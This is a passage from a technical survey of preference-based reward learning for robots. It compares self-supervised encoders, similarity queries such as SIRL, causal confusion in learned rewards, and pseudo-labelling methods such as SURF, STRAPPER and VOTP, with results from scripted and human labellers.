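| Features | Zheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward–backward | 271 | 386 | 624 |
| HILP | 116 | 194 | 353 |
| TD-JEPA | 185 | not tested | 669 |

TD-JEPA does worse than forward–backward features in one paper and better in another. On cheetah, frozen forward–backward features score 624, as high as the 622 that FB-PbRL reached after fine-tuning on 2,000 comparisons. The choice of implementation therefore seems to matter about as much on cheetah as letting labels change the encoder.

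## Do features learned without people match what people care about?

Features learned without people often match what people care about only in part, because an encoder trained to predict or rebuild recordings keeps whatever helps with that task, whether or not anyone values it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in unlabelled trajectories specifies which features PREC's encoder should preserve. Their scripted users' preferences depended mostly on quantities that a dynamics encoder is likely to keep, so their experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. Several groups have instead asked people to help shape the features. This worked clearly better in simulation and somewhat better with real people, but the comparisons rarely used the same number of human answers for both approaches.

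### A cup near a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The owner wants the mug to stay upright and away from the laptop. To predict how the arm will move, an encoder needs the positions and speeds of the joints. The laptop never moves, so an encoder that predicts the *change* in state can drop the laptop's position, which leaves the owner's wish outside the feature span. An encoder that predicts the full next state would keep the positions of both the mug and the laptop, but the owner cares about the distance between them, which a weighted sum of coordinates cannot express.

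The encoder also keeps many details that the owner doesn't care about. The arm can carry the mug along the same path with its elbow high or low. These two movements differ in most of their joint angles, so they may be far apart in feature space, although the owner would call them the same. Shifting the path sideways until it crosses the laptop might change the joint angles only slightly, but the owner would object.

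### Asking which movements are alike

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) asks people about similarity instead of preference. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. The answer doesn't depend on which trajectory is best, so people with opposite preferences can give the same answer. Someone carrying a full mug may want it far from the laptop, while someone with a small espresso may want it close by to keep the rest of the table clear. Both would group trajectories by distance from the laptop.

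Let $\phi$ be an encoder that turns a whole trajectory into a short list of features, and let $d(A,B)=\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(B)\rVert^2$. If the person pairs $A$ with $B$ and leaves out $C$, the loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\,d(A,B)-d(A,C)+\alpha\big)+\max\big(0,\,d(A,B)-d(B,C)+\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose $d(A,B)=4$, $d(A,C)=1$, $d(B,C)=5$ and $\alpha=1$. The first term is 4 and the second is 0. Training therefore moves $A$ and $B$ together and pushes $C$ away from $A$, until $C$ is further from both than they are from each other by at least the margin.

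Bobu and colleagues tested this in two simulated environments. GridRobot moves through a small grid with a laptop and two obstacles, and 19 numbers describe each trajectory. JacoRobot is a seven-joint arm at a table with a laptop and a person, and each trajectory has 21 steps of 97 numbers, or 2,037 in total. A program gave the answers using four features that the encoder never received. For the arm, these were height above the table, how upright the hand was, horizontal distance from the laptop, and distance from the person.

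Bobu and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder trained without human input, encoders trained on preferences from one, 10 or 50 simulated people, and an encoder with random weights. Each compressed a trajectory into six features. The researchers measured how well weighted sums of these features recovered the four true ones. They also trained reward models for 20 new sets of preferences, using 10 to 190 comparisons for each, and checked the models' predictions on other pairs.

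With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat every alternative on both measures in both environments. The autoencoder did about as well as the other alternatives on the grid but much worse on the arm. But with only 100 answers on the arm, SIRL's reward models did no better than chance. The encoders trained on preferences often did worse than random weights, probably because they learned features that happened to correlate with the training preferences.

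SIRL worked best with its encoder frozen, while all the other encoders worked better when they continued training on the new preference labels. The reported results use the better setting for each. The autoencoder therefore lost even though the labels could correct its features, which makes the result more convincing.

Two differences limit how far this result applies to the encoders in earlier sections. The autoencoder compressed 2,037 numbers into six features, which left little room for anything that took up only a small part of the input. PREC's encoder has 128 features for a much smaller input. The autoencoder also reconstructs positions and doesn't predict the effect of an action. SIRL is good evidence against a narrow autoencoder, but it doesn't show how well forward dynamics or self-prediction would do.

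### Ten people and a smaller effect

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues simplified the arm's task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario. In one, for example, smoke in the kitchen made it wise to keep the robot high above the table. With their scenario in mind, each person answered 100 preference questions. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each person on 70 of those answers and tested how well it predicted the other 30.

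SIRL's features were about twice as predictive of the two true features as a random encoder's. Its reward models also predicted preferences better, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. The reported statistics imply that the choice of encoder explained about 25% of the variation in accuracy ($F(1,18)=6.02$, $p=0.025$). This fell to about 21% ($p=0.043$) when the encoder was trained on nine people's answers and tested on the tenth person's preferences. It rose to about 47% when simulated preferences replaced the human ones and the encoder was still trained on human answers. Errors in the human preference labels therefore probably explain part of why the effect was smaller than in simulation.

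The similarity answers also had problems. Some people judged the same movement differently depending on the camera angle. Others struggled when two trajectories matched in height but not in distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which feature mattered more. That decision depends on preferences, so the questions are not entirely neutral. Bobu and colleagues also told participants which two features mattered, and note that this "almost engineered" the representation they hoped to discover.

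The study compared SIRL only with random weights, which had been the strongest realistic alternative in simulation. It therefore shows that novices' similarity answers contain useful information, but not that, with real people, they work better than label-free pretraining.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

SIRL's experiments test only how well preferences are predicted and train no policies. That matters because a reward model can predict preferences very well and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) demonstrated this in three simulated tasks. Each reward model learned from 52,326 correct comparisons and had all the information needed to work out the true reward.

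| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly every recorded trajectory of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving forward was therefore correlated with getting closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving forward. The policy trained on this reward carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head and sometimes past it. The learned reward gave this policy an average score of 277, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person properly, so reinforcement learning had optimized the reward successfully and the error was in the reward itself.

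In this kind of error, called *causal confusion*, a model relies on something that accompanies the cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning. The large number of labels gave little protection against it. That number is exactly how many pairs 324 trajectories can form, so the comparisons almost certainly covered only a few hundred distinct movements.

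The reaching task suggests a particular risk for dynamics encoders. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the size of the torques, not on joint angles or speeds. But fast movement happened to go with high reward in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion. A dynamics encoder must keep joint angles and speeds to predict motion. The reward models Tien and colleagues tested had no pretrained encoder, so it is an inference that one would have the same problem, but pretraining on dynamics would certainly not remove these inputs.

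Discarding too much information is just as harmful. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food on the spoon, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also could not observe the food succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model lacking this feature.

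In the scratching task, more labels, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once people added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The raw state already contained everything needed to compute that signal, but the reward model never learned to compute it from preferences.

Choosing the right inputs would not have fixed the feeding task, because the reward does depend on the misleading quantity, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The reward model needed either the distance between the spoon and the mouth as a feature or some comparisons in which the spoon went past the mouth. It could learn the distance feature from similarity questions, but only if they included trajectories in which the spoon went past the mouth.

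### Scoring behaviour by its resemblance to good examples

If people shape the features well enough, resemblance to good behaviour can itself serve as the reward. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, do this for robots with cameras. Their method, RAPL, shows a person three videos to rank from best to worst. Training treats the best video as a reference point and assumes that the second-best resembles it more than the worst does:

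$$P(\text{second is closer than third})=\frac{e^{-d_{12}}}{e^{-d_{12}}+e^{-d_{13}}},$$

where $d_{12}$ and $d_{13}$ are the distances from the best video to the other two. To find a distance, software matches the frames of one video to those of the other at the lowest total cost, a technique called *optimal transport*. The robot's reward is then how closely its own frames match those of a preferred demonstration. The matching ignores the order of the frames, so it could not distinguish a video from the same video played backwards.

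RAPL starts with an image network trained to classify photographs and uses the rankings to adjust only its last layer. In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a scripted labeller, RAPL's reward led to about 70% success, and with 25 it led to about 45%. No alternative got much above 10%. The alternatives included encoders pretrained on large video collections and one trained on the task's own demonstrations. These used the same frame-matching reward as RAPL, so the gap comes from the features, though only RAPL had rankings to learn from.

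An ordinary reward model received the same 150 rankings as RAPL and started from the same image network, but it also failed. With 300 rankings, it improved only slightly. However, RAPL's reward also uses ten expert demonstration videos that the ordinary model never received, and some of its advantage may come from them.

On a real robot arm, Tian and colleagues collected 20 rankings for each of three tasks, such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edge. RAPL used these to produce 200 artificial rankings and adjusted the robot's policy with them. The robot then behaved as the user wanted in 67% of trials on average across the three tasks, up from 27%. An ordinary reward model reached 27% with the same 20 rankings and 50% with 60. Encoders that used no rankings reached between 17% and 37%. Each task had only 15 test set-ups, so small differences mean little, but RAPL's improvement over the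 original policy is large.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use a related reward to limit the harm from wrong labels. Their method, SARA, takes ordinary comparisons, splits the pairs up, and puts all the winners in one set and all the losers in another. In each round of training, it divides both sets at random into halves and computes one feature vector per half. A contrastive loss pulls the two winning halves together, does the same for the losing halves, and pushes winners and losers apart. Afterwards, the reward at step $t$ is

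$$r_t=\cos(z_t,\,z_{\text{win}}),$$

where $z_t$ represents the trajectory so far and $z_{\text{win}}$ represents the whole set of winners. A wrong label puts one bad trajectory among many good ones, where it has little influence on the shared vector. The cost is that SARA forgets who beat whom. A decent walk that lost to a better one ends up in the same set as the falls.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on human comparisons for D4RL tasks and flipped some of the labels. The averages below come from their results on six datasets. The last column shows results for a Preference Transformer that discards the labels that differ most from its predictions.

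| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | With suspicious labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

SARA does no better than the other methods with the original labels, but its returns barely fall when 20% of the labels are wrong. However, policies trained on the true reward average only 76.2, so these recordings are a poor test of reward quality, a problem Shin and colleagues found in many offline datasets. The correlation between learned and true rewards is more informative. It averages 0.49 for SARA with the original labels and 0.37 with 20% flipped, compared with 0.17 and 0.01 for the Preference Transformer. Rajaram and colleagues also report that SARA's lead in returns is statistically significant ($p<0.01$), but their test treats results from the same dataset at four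 error rates as independent.

SARA trains its encoder only on the 100 to 500 labelled pairs and uses the other recordings only when scoring them. Its resistance to errors therefore doesn't come from label-free pretraining, and combining the two could in principle bring a further benefit.

### Getting more from each question

A person who compares two segments knows more than the answer records. They know whether the choice was easy, for example, and Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, use that information. People either choose the better segment or say that the two are too similar to call. One loss moves the segments of a clear pair apart in feature space and those of an unclear pair together. Another works on two clear pairs at once. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the features of the winner and loser in one pair, and $z'_+$ and $z'_-$ those in the other, it minimises

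$$d(z_+,z'_+)+d(z_-,z'_-)-d(z_+,z'_-)-d(z'_+,z_-),$$

which gathers winners near winners and losers near losers. Because any two pairs can be combined, 100 clear answers provide 4,950 training examples, although these are far from independent.

The encoder also trains on unlabelled trajectories by reconstructing their actions. Its features help choose which pairs of trajectories to ask about next, but they are not inputs to the reward model. The software favours pairs whose distance in feature space is typical of pairs that get clear answers, then picks from these the pairs for which several reward models give different predictions.

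This addresses the earlier worry that choosing pairs by disagreement produces close calls. On a dial-turning task, a scripted labeller could decide 76% of CLARIFY's pairs but only 32% of those chosen by disagreement alone, as in OPRL. CLARIFY's policies succeeded 78% of the time and OPRL's 57%. Choosing only the clearest pairs lowered success to 61%, probably because those pairs were too similar to one another to give the reward model new information.

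Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with real people, who gave 100 answers in each of three runs on walker-walk. CLARIFY's policies earned an average return of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. People's answers agreed with the programmed reward 87% of the time on CLARIFY's pairs and 67% on OPRL's. Better questions therefore led to fewer apparent mistakes in the answers, leaving fewer for a learning method to handle.

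In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to explain their preferences. After choosing between two clips of a robot driving around obstacles, the annotator ticks reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has a second output that predicts the ticked reasons from the same features as the score. The model's training loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.2 times the error on the reasons. An optional third term uses no human input and penalises large scores and sudden changes between steps.

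The experiments used 350 annotated comparisons and added the learned reward to a hand-written one, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, followed by the share of blind comparisons in which three annotators favoured the policy.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67%, 33% | 65%, 23% |
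| Preferences and reasons | 73%, 65% | 68%, 67% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 75%, 68% | 82%, 82% |
| All three | 78%, 67% | 73%, 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with preferences alone. But smoothing, which required no extra work from the annotators, helped at least as much in every column, and adding reasons to smoothing gave no consistent further gain. Reasons may still be valuable for checking what a reward model has learned. The experiment is also a weak test of whether reasons improve features, because Nayak and colleagues designed the inputs by hand and included quantities such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Reasons might matter more in a task like scratching, where the reward model had to learn the important feature on its own.

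### Pretraining first, then asking

Human answers used to shape features are as scarce and error-prone as any others. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one real task took about a day, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that SIRL sometimes needs hundreds of answers. A natural response is to pretrain without labels and then use people's answers to correct the learned features.

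Bobu and colleagues tried this by pretraining SIRL's encoder as a variational autoencoder before training it on similarity answers. Pretraining helped on the grid, but on the arm its effect depended on the number of answers. With 100 answers, it raised SIRL from chance to the autoencoder's level. With 1,000, the pretrained version still beat the other methods but did worse than SIRL trained from scratch, because pretraining had given it a poor starting point. They still regard the two approaches as complementary, with self-supervision removing many irrelevant features and similarity answers refining the rest. A better pretraining objective might avoid the loss in performance at 1,000 answers.

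In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) offer another way to combine them. They freeze an encoder trained by masked prediction and train a small summarising network on top with a triplet loss. In the label-free version, two differently masked copies of one trajectory must be closer to each other than to another trajectory. In the second version, two trajectories preferred by the same annotator must be closer to each other than to one preferred by someone else. This requires a record of who gave each answer, but annotators don't have to answer any additional questions.

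Most comparisons between the two approaches don't adequately control for the number of questions people answer. Bobu and colleagues gave SIRL and the preference-trained encoders equal numbers of answers for pretraining, but they gave the autoencoder none, and no extra preference labels to compensate. The fairest test is an ablation of CLARIFY that removes the encoder's two preference-based losses but keeps the number of answers the same. Without those losses, the encoder appears to learn only from reconstructing actions. On a sweeping task, success was 40% with that encoder and 68% with the full one. This result favours features shaped by human preferences, but only for choosing which questions to ask.

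The comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests the opposite. FB-PbRL, which uses frozen features, beat CLARIFY on most tasks with the same number of labels. However, the two methods also train their policies differently, which could explain the result.

A direct test could collect 3,000 answers from 20 users and compare two groups of reward models. The first group would use a label-free encoder, so all 3,000 answers could be preferences, or 150 per user. For the second, 1,000 of the answers would go to shared similarity questions, leaving 100 preferences per user. The number of users would probably affect the result, since 1,000 similarity answers are a lot for one person but only ten each for a hundred people.

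## What else can unlabelled trajectories contribute?

Unlabelled trajectories can also train the reward head, once software has filled in the missing labels. These *pseudo-labels* can come from the reward model's own predictions, from a person's answers about similar-looking segments, or from people's answers about other tasks. These methods add labels, while a pretrained encoder improves the features, so in principle the two can be combined. So far, researchers have mostly tested them as alternatives.

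### Labels from the reward model itself

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. Their method works as follows:

1. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
2. Software draws random pairs of segments from the robot's stored experience, 10 or 100 for every labelled pair.
3. The reward model predicts which segment of each pair is better. If it gives that answer a probability above a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), the answer becomes a pseudo-label. Otherwise, software skips the pair.
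4. The reward model trains on both kinds of label with the usual cross-entropy loss.

SURF also uses *temporal cropping*. It cuts each 60-step segment to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeps the label, on the assumption that a person would still prefer the same clip if it started a few frames later. Both segments in a pair are cut to the same length because the reward model adds up each step's score.

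The high threshold makes each pseudo-label weak, because a label's gradient shrinks as the model agrees with it more. Without cropping, an accepted pseudo-label gives a gradient of at most 0.01 on the scores, compared with 0.5 for a human label on a pair the model is undecided about. Cropping strengthens the pseudo-labels a little, because the model predicts from the full segments but trains on the cropped ones. If the difference in score is spread evenly over the steps, cropping from 60 to 50 steps lowers a 99% prediction to 97.9%, which roughly doubles the gradient.

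The pseudo-labels still made a large difference. On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both helped more. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 labels, although SURF trailed REED on walking and running. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

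### How a confident mistake spreads

A confident reward model can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the user disliked leaning, but weights of 0 for speed and +2 for tilt fit the labels perfectly because the faster segment always leaned 0.25 more. Suppose the reward model has learned these weights, and SURF draws two unlabelled pairs, each with a steady walk and a lunge at the same speed.

In the first pair, the lunge leans 2.5 more than the walk, so its score is 5 higher. The model predicts a 99.3% chance that the lunge is preferred, and SURF uses "lunge" as a pseudo-label. In the second pair, the lunge leans only 2.2 more. The predicted chance is 98.8%, and SURF skips the pair because this is below 99%. Training on the first pair increases the tilt weight. Once the weight reaches 2.1, the prediction for the second pair passes 99%, and SURF starts using that pair too to train the model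 to score leaning higher.

The human labels don't prevent this, because every prediction on the labelled pairs stays the same if the speed weight falls to −0.025 as the tilt weight rises to 2.1. One correct human answer about the first pair would affect the weights about 148 times as strongly as its pseudo-label. But SURF requests human labels for pairs on which its three reward models disagree, so if all three reward leaning, a person may never label that pair. Adding the pseudo-labelled pairs to the comparison matrix would also raise its smallest eigenvalue above zero, as if someone had asked the user about tilt.

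Something similar may have happened in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where Tung Luu and colleagues gave SURF only 10 labels. On recordings of a simulated hopper, a reward model trained on the 10 labels alone led to a score of 36.5. Adding SURF's pseudo-labels cut the score to 9.3, below the 28.0 of a policy trained with every reward set to zero. Luu and colleagues suspect that the pseudo-labels reinforced the reward model's early mistakes. On similar recordings of a two-legged walker, the pseudo-labels instead doubled the score, from 32.4 to 64.9.

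*PerSPL*, the method for language models described earlier, restarts the reward model from random weights before each round of training and calibrates the model's confidence only on comparisons that people have labelled. These safeguards should stop a model from becoming more confident just because it has trained on its own answers. They would not correct the tilt weight, because the human labels contain no evidence about tilt on its own.

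### Similar segments with opposite labels

Pseudo-labelling methods often add *consistency regularisation*, which trains a model to give the same prediction for an input and a slightly altered copy. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that this can harm preference learning. Suppose one car drives smoothly and stops for a pedestrian, a second drives almost identically but doesn't stop, and a third drives crookedly but carefully. A person would prefer the first car to the third, but the third to the second. Kang and colleagues use the term *similarity trap* for cases like this, where nearly identical trajectories need different predictions. Temporal cropping carries the same risk, because it could cut out the pedestrian and keep the label.

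STRAPPER first trains a teacher model on the human labels. The teacher predicts a preference probability for each unlabelled pair, and a student model trains on those probabilities together with the human labels. The student then becomes the next teacher. When the teacher's probabilities are near 50%, ordinary cross-entropy would push the student's predictions towards 50% too. To counter this, STRAPPER subtracts a second loss, which compares the student's prediction for one pair with the label of an unrelated pair.

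A short calculation shows what this *peer regularisation* does. Let $y$ be the label, $p$ the predicted probability that segment A is better, and $D=R(A)-R(B)$. If each side wins half the time, the unrelated label averages ½, and the expected loss is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)+\tfrac12\log p+\tfrac12\log(1-p)=-\big(y-\tfrac12\big)D .$$

Each label now contributes a constant $y-\tfrac12$ to the update of the score difference, whatever the model already predicts. A tie therefore has no effect, and a wrong label has no more influence than a right one. Randomly flipping labels at rate $e$ multiplies the average contribution by $1-2e$ but doesn't change its direction. This could explain why STRAPPER coped better than PEBBLE and three other semi-supervised methods when Kang and colleagues made the scripted labels on walker-walk less reliable.

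If the teacher gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%, the same formula keeps pushing the student's probability for that answer towards 100%. Peer regularisation therefore helps against indecision and random errors but can strengthen a consistent mistake.

The results also depended on the task. Consistency regularisation alone worked well for walking but poorly for opening a window or pressing a button. With peer regularisation, STRAPPER matched or beat SURF on the robot-arm tasks but lost performance on walking. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences are rarely fatal in walking. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

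### Labels from the features of a video model

VOTP, Luu and colleagues' method, labels pairs without relying on the reward model. It uses S3D, a pretrained video network, to turn each clip into a vector, and matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones by optimal transport, as RAPL does with single frames.

Suppose a person preferred clip W to clip L, and X and Y are two unlabelled clips. Optimal transport divides each clip's share among the clips on the other side, at the lowest total distance in feature space:

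| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| W (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| L (rejected) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that X is better than Y is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The highest possible value is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the evidence from all of them. It keeps the pseudo-label only if the score passes a threshold, which lies between 0.15 and 0.45 in the simulated tasks.

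VOTP labels one pair of clips at a time and matches each clip in the pair to half of the labelled material. Even if X and Y are both good walks, they can't both match all the preferred clips, so VOTP has to compare them. This may be why VOTP worked better than three simpler rules that used only similarity to the labelled clips.

The experiments used 10 human or scripted labels per dataset, plus a pool of 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion or 50,000 for Meta-World. The table gives normalised scores for locomotion and success rates for Meta-World. The averages are calculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages are wrong.

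| Recordings | Zero reward | 10 labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium-replay) | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Four locomotion datasets | 50.4 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Four Meta-World tasks | 51.4 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 71.0 |

In Meta-World, SURF performs much better than training on the 10 labels alone, but only about as well as a policy trained with zero reward. VOTP performs clearly better than SURF and closes most of the gap between zero reward and the true reward. More human labels would have a similar effect, since a reward model without pseudo-labels needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward in locomotion and about 1,000 in Meta-World.

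VOTP's errors come from its features. Luu and colleagues checked its pseudo-labels on seven datasets. On six of them, between 90% and 99% of the labels were right, but only 67% were right when a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole. LiRE also did better than VOTP on that task. Perhaps the puck is too small to affect the features much. Luu and colleagues also warn that any bias in the video model can pass into the reward.

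Replacing the scripted labels with human ones on seven datasets lowered the average only from 78.6 to 75.5. A real robot arm trained using VOTP and five human labels lifted a banana in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 using a reward model trained on the labels alone. With 10 labels, it opened a drawer in 7 trials, compared with 5. These small differences could easily be due to chance.

### Labels from other tasks

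Someone who has already taught a robot to open windows and drawers may not need to start again with doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the whole reward model on earlier tasks. They use MAML, a *meta-learning* algorithm that looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which a little training is enough to learn a task:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

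Here $L_i$ is the preference loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The formula measures the loss on each task after one training step on that task, so the starting weights don't have to suit any task by themselves. Each time a person gives new labels, the reward model adapts again from the starting weights, using all the labels for the new task. Continuing to train from the latest weights worked less well.

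On six new Meta-World tasks, the method generally matched PEBBLE's performance with a twentieth of the labels. But pretraining used 10 earlier tasks with 25 variations each, and 6,000 artificial comparisons per variation. All 1.5 million comparisons were labelled from known rewards. The method therefore saves human labels on a new task only if someone already has plenty of information about related tasks.

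A pretrained reward model can also encourage behaviour from earlier tasks that doesn't suit the new one. In a door-closing task with human labels, PEBBLE made some progress, probably by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh think their pretrained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which was unnecessary. In a separate test with four users, performance fell when a user's answers agreed with the programmed reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because each user trained one policy with the method.

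*PEARL* (2023) needs no human labels on the new task. It uses optimal transport to match trajectories from a labelled task to trajectories from the new one, then copies the labels across. However, it compares raw states and actions, so both tasks must have the same number of inputs.

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) match learned features instead. They collected 100 human comparisons on each of a few source tasks, usually three for Meta-World, and used them to train a trajectory encoder and a reward model. They also trained a variational autoencoder to compress the difference between the two trajectories in a pair, with an extra loss that makes it keep the information needed to predict the label. Each task has its own small input network, so the robots can have different bodies.

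On the new task, the robot practises without any human labels:

1. The encoder and the autoencoder turn pairs of its trajectories into points in the learned space.
2. Optimal transport matches these points with labelled pairs from the source tasks.
3. The matched source pairs vote on a pseudo-label. If 70% of the weight goes to one answer, the confidence is 0.7.
4. PrefO2O multiplies this by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the autoencoder's error relative to its average on the source tasks. An error twice the average lowers the confidence from 0.7 to about 0.09.
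5. The reward model and the encoder train on the pseudo-labels, weighted by this confidence, while the autoencoder stays frozen.

It is unclear how PrefO2O's matching step determines which trajectory in a pair is better. The step uses a version of optimal transport that compares only the distances *within* each set of points. Swapping the two trajectories in every pair from the new task would reverse all the correct labels. But if the autoencoder turns a swapped pair into its mirror image, the distances stay the same and the method produces the same labels as before. Something must distinguish the two directions, because the pseudo-labels were more accurate than PEARL's in every benchmark. It may be an asymmetry in the autoencoder, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss the issue.

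In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat policies trained with labels from the true reward. Transfer to a different robot body lowered its performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly with the same few source labels, even though it also received 100 human labels on the new task. On a real arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an adapted version of PEARL.

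Wang and colleagues found that the learned preferences correlated with approaching the object, moving in a direct path and, more weakly, moving smoothly. These are sensible defaults, but they could fail for the robot carrying a mug past a laptop. If the direct path crosses the laptop and no source task penalised that, PrefO2O would probably favour that path. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference absent from every source task remains an open problem.

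### Do these methods compete with pretraining?

The methods get their information from different places, so they make different mistakes:

| Method | Source of supervision | Error it can spread | Combined with a self-supervised encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | The reward model's own predictions | Confident mistakes | No, only compared with REED |
| STRAPPER | A teacher trained on the same labels | The teacher's consistent mistakes | No |
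| VOTP | A few labels, spread by visual similarity | Wrong labels for clips that differ in ways the features miss | It uses a pretrained video encoder, but only to make labels |
| Few-shot preference learning | Known rewards on earlier tasks and new human labels | Habits from earlier tasks | No |
| PrefO2O | Human labels on source tasks | Preferences that don't suit the new task | Partly: it adds an autoencoder, trained on labelled source pairs |
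| Pretrained encoder | The recordings themselves | Missing or misleading features | Not applicable |

REED and SURF could be combined with little change to either. Metcalf and colleagues point out that REED still learns the reward itself only from labelled comparisons. SURF could supply more of those. Park and colleagues expected representation learning to be crucial for camera images but left it to future work. *S-EPOA* (2024) comes close to this combination by adding SURF's technique to unsupervised pretraining, but it pretrains the robot's policy rather than the reward model's encoder.

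Combining REED and SURF might yield less than the sum of their separate gains, because both help most when labels are scarce. In joint training, thousands of wrong pseudo-labels could also distort the encoder, so freezing it would be safer.

Combining a self-supervised encoder with VOTP is more promising, because better features can make VOTP's pseudo-labels more accurate. In VOTP's experiments, video encoders generally did better than image encoders. Luu and colleagues suggest adding newer self-supervised encoders. An encoder trained on the robot's own states and actions could also detect differences in torque. A fair test would compare four versions trained on the same human labels: neither method, the encoder alone, the pseudo-labels alone, and both.

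## Do results with simulated labellers hold for real people?

Results with simulated labellers hold only partly for real people. In one careful comparison, labels from people and from a script produced equally good policies for the first part of training, but not afterwards. In another, the ranking of two reward models reversed when human labels replaced scripted ones. There is little evidence from human labellers on encoders trained without preference labels. Kim and colleagues used only scripted users, the ten-person SIRL study compared its features only with random ones, and FB-PbRL has human results on three datasets.

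Scripts are still useful because they can label the same pairs for every method, make errors at a known rate and label thousands of pairs at almost no cost. However, testing with scripts cannot show that the programmed reward is the wrong target. Even the error-prone labellers of Lee and colleagues base their answers on that reward and then distort them.

### A crowd and a script train the same walker

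Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using PEBBLE with REED's cosine loss. In each of ten rounds, software picked 200 pairs of clips and 50 people judged each pair. The majority answer became the label. Each reward model trained on 100 labels per round. In parallel runs, the oracle labeller supplied the labels instead. The last round was at step 190,000, and the policies trained until step 500,000. The table gives normalised returns.

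| Task | Up to the last round: people | Up to the last round: script | Afterwards: people | Afterwards: script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. This doesn't fit well with their data, in which people agreed with one another most just before their policies fell behind. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

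The human labellers may have agreed on something other than the programmed reward. The normalised return uses the same reward as the simulated labeller, so a policy that people prefer can still score lower. However, the policy trained on human labels to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times, so the labels may have missed part of the task. Blind comparisons of the finished policies would help to distinguish between these explanations.

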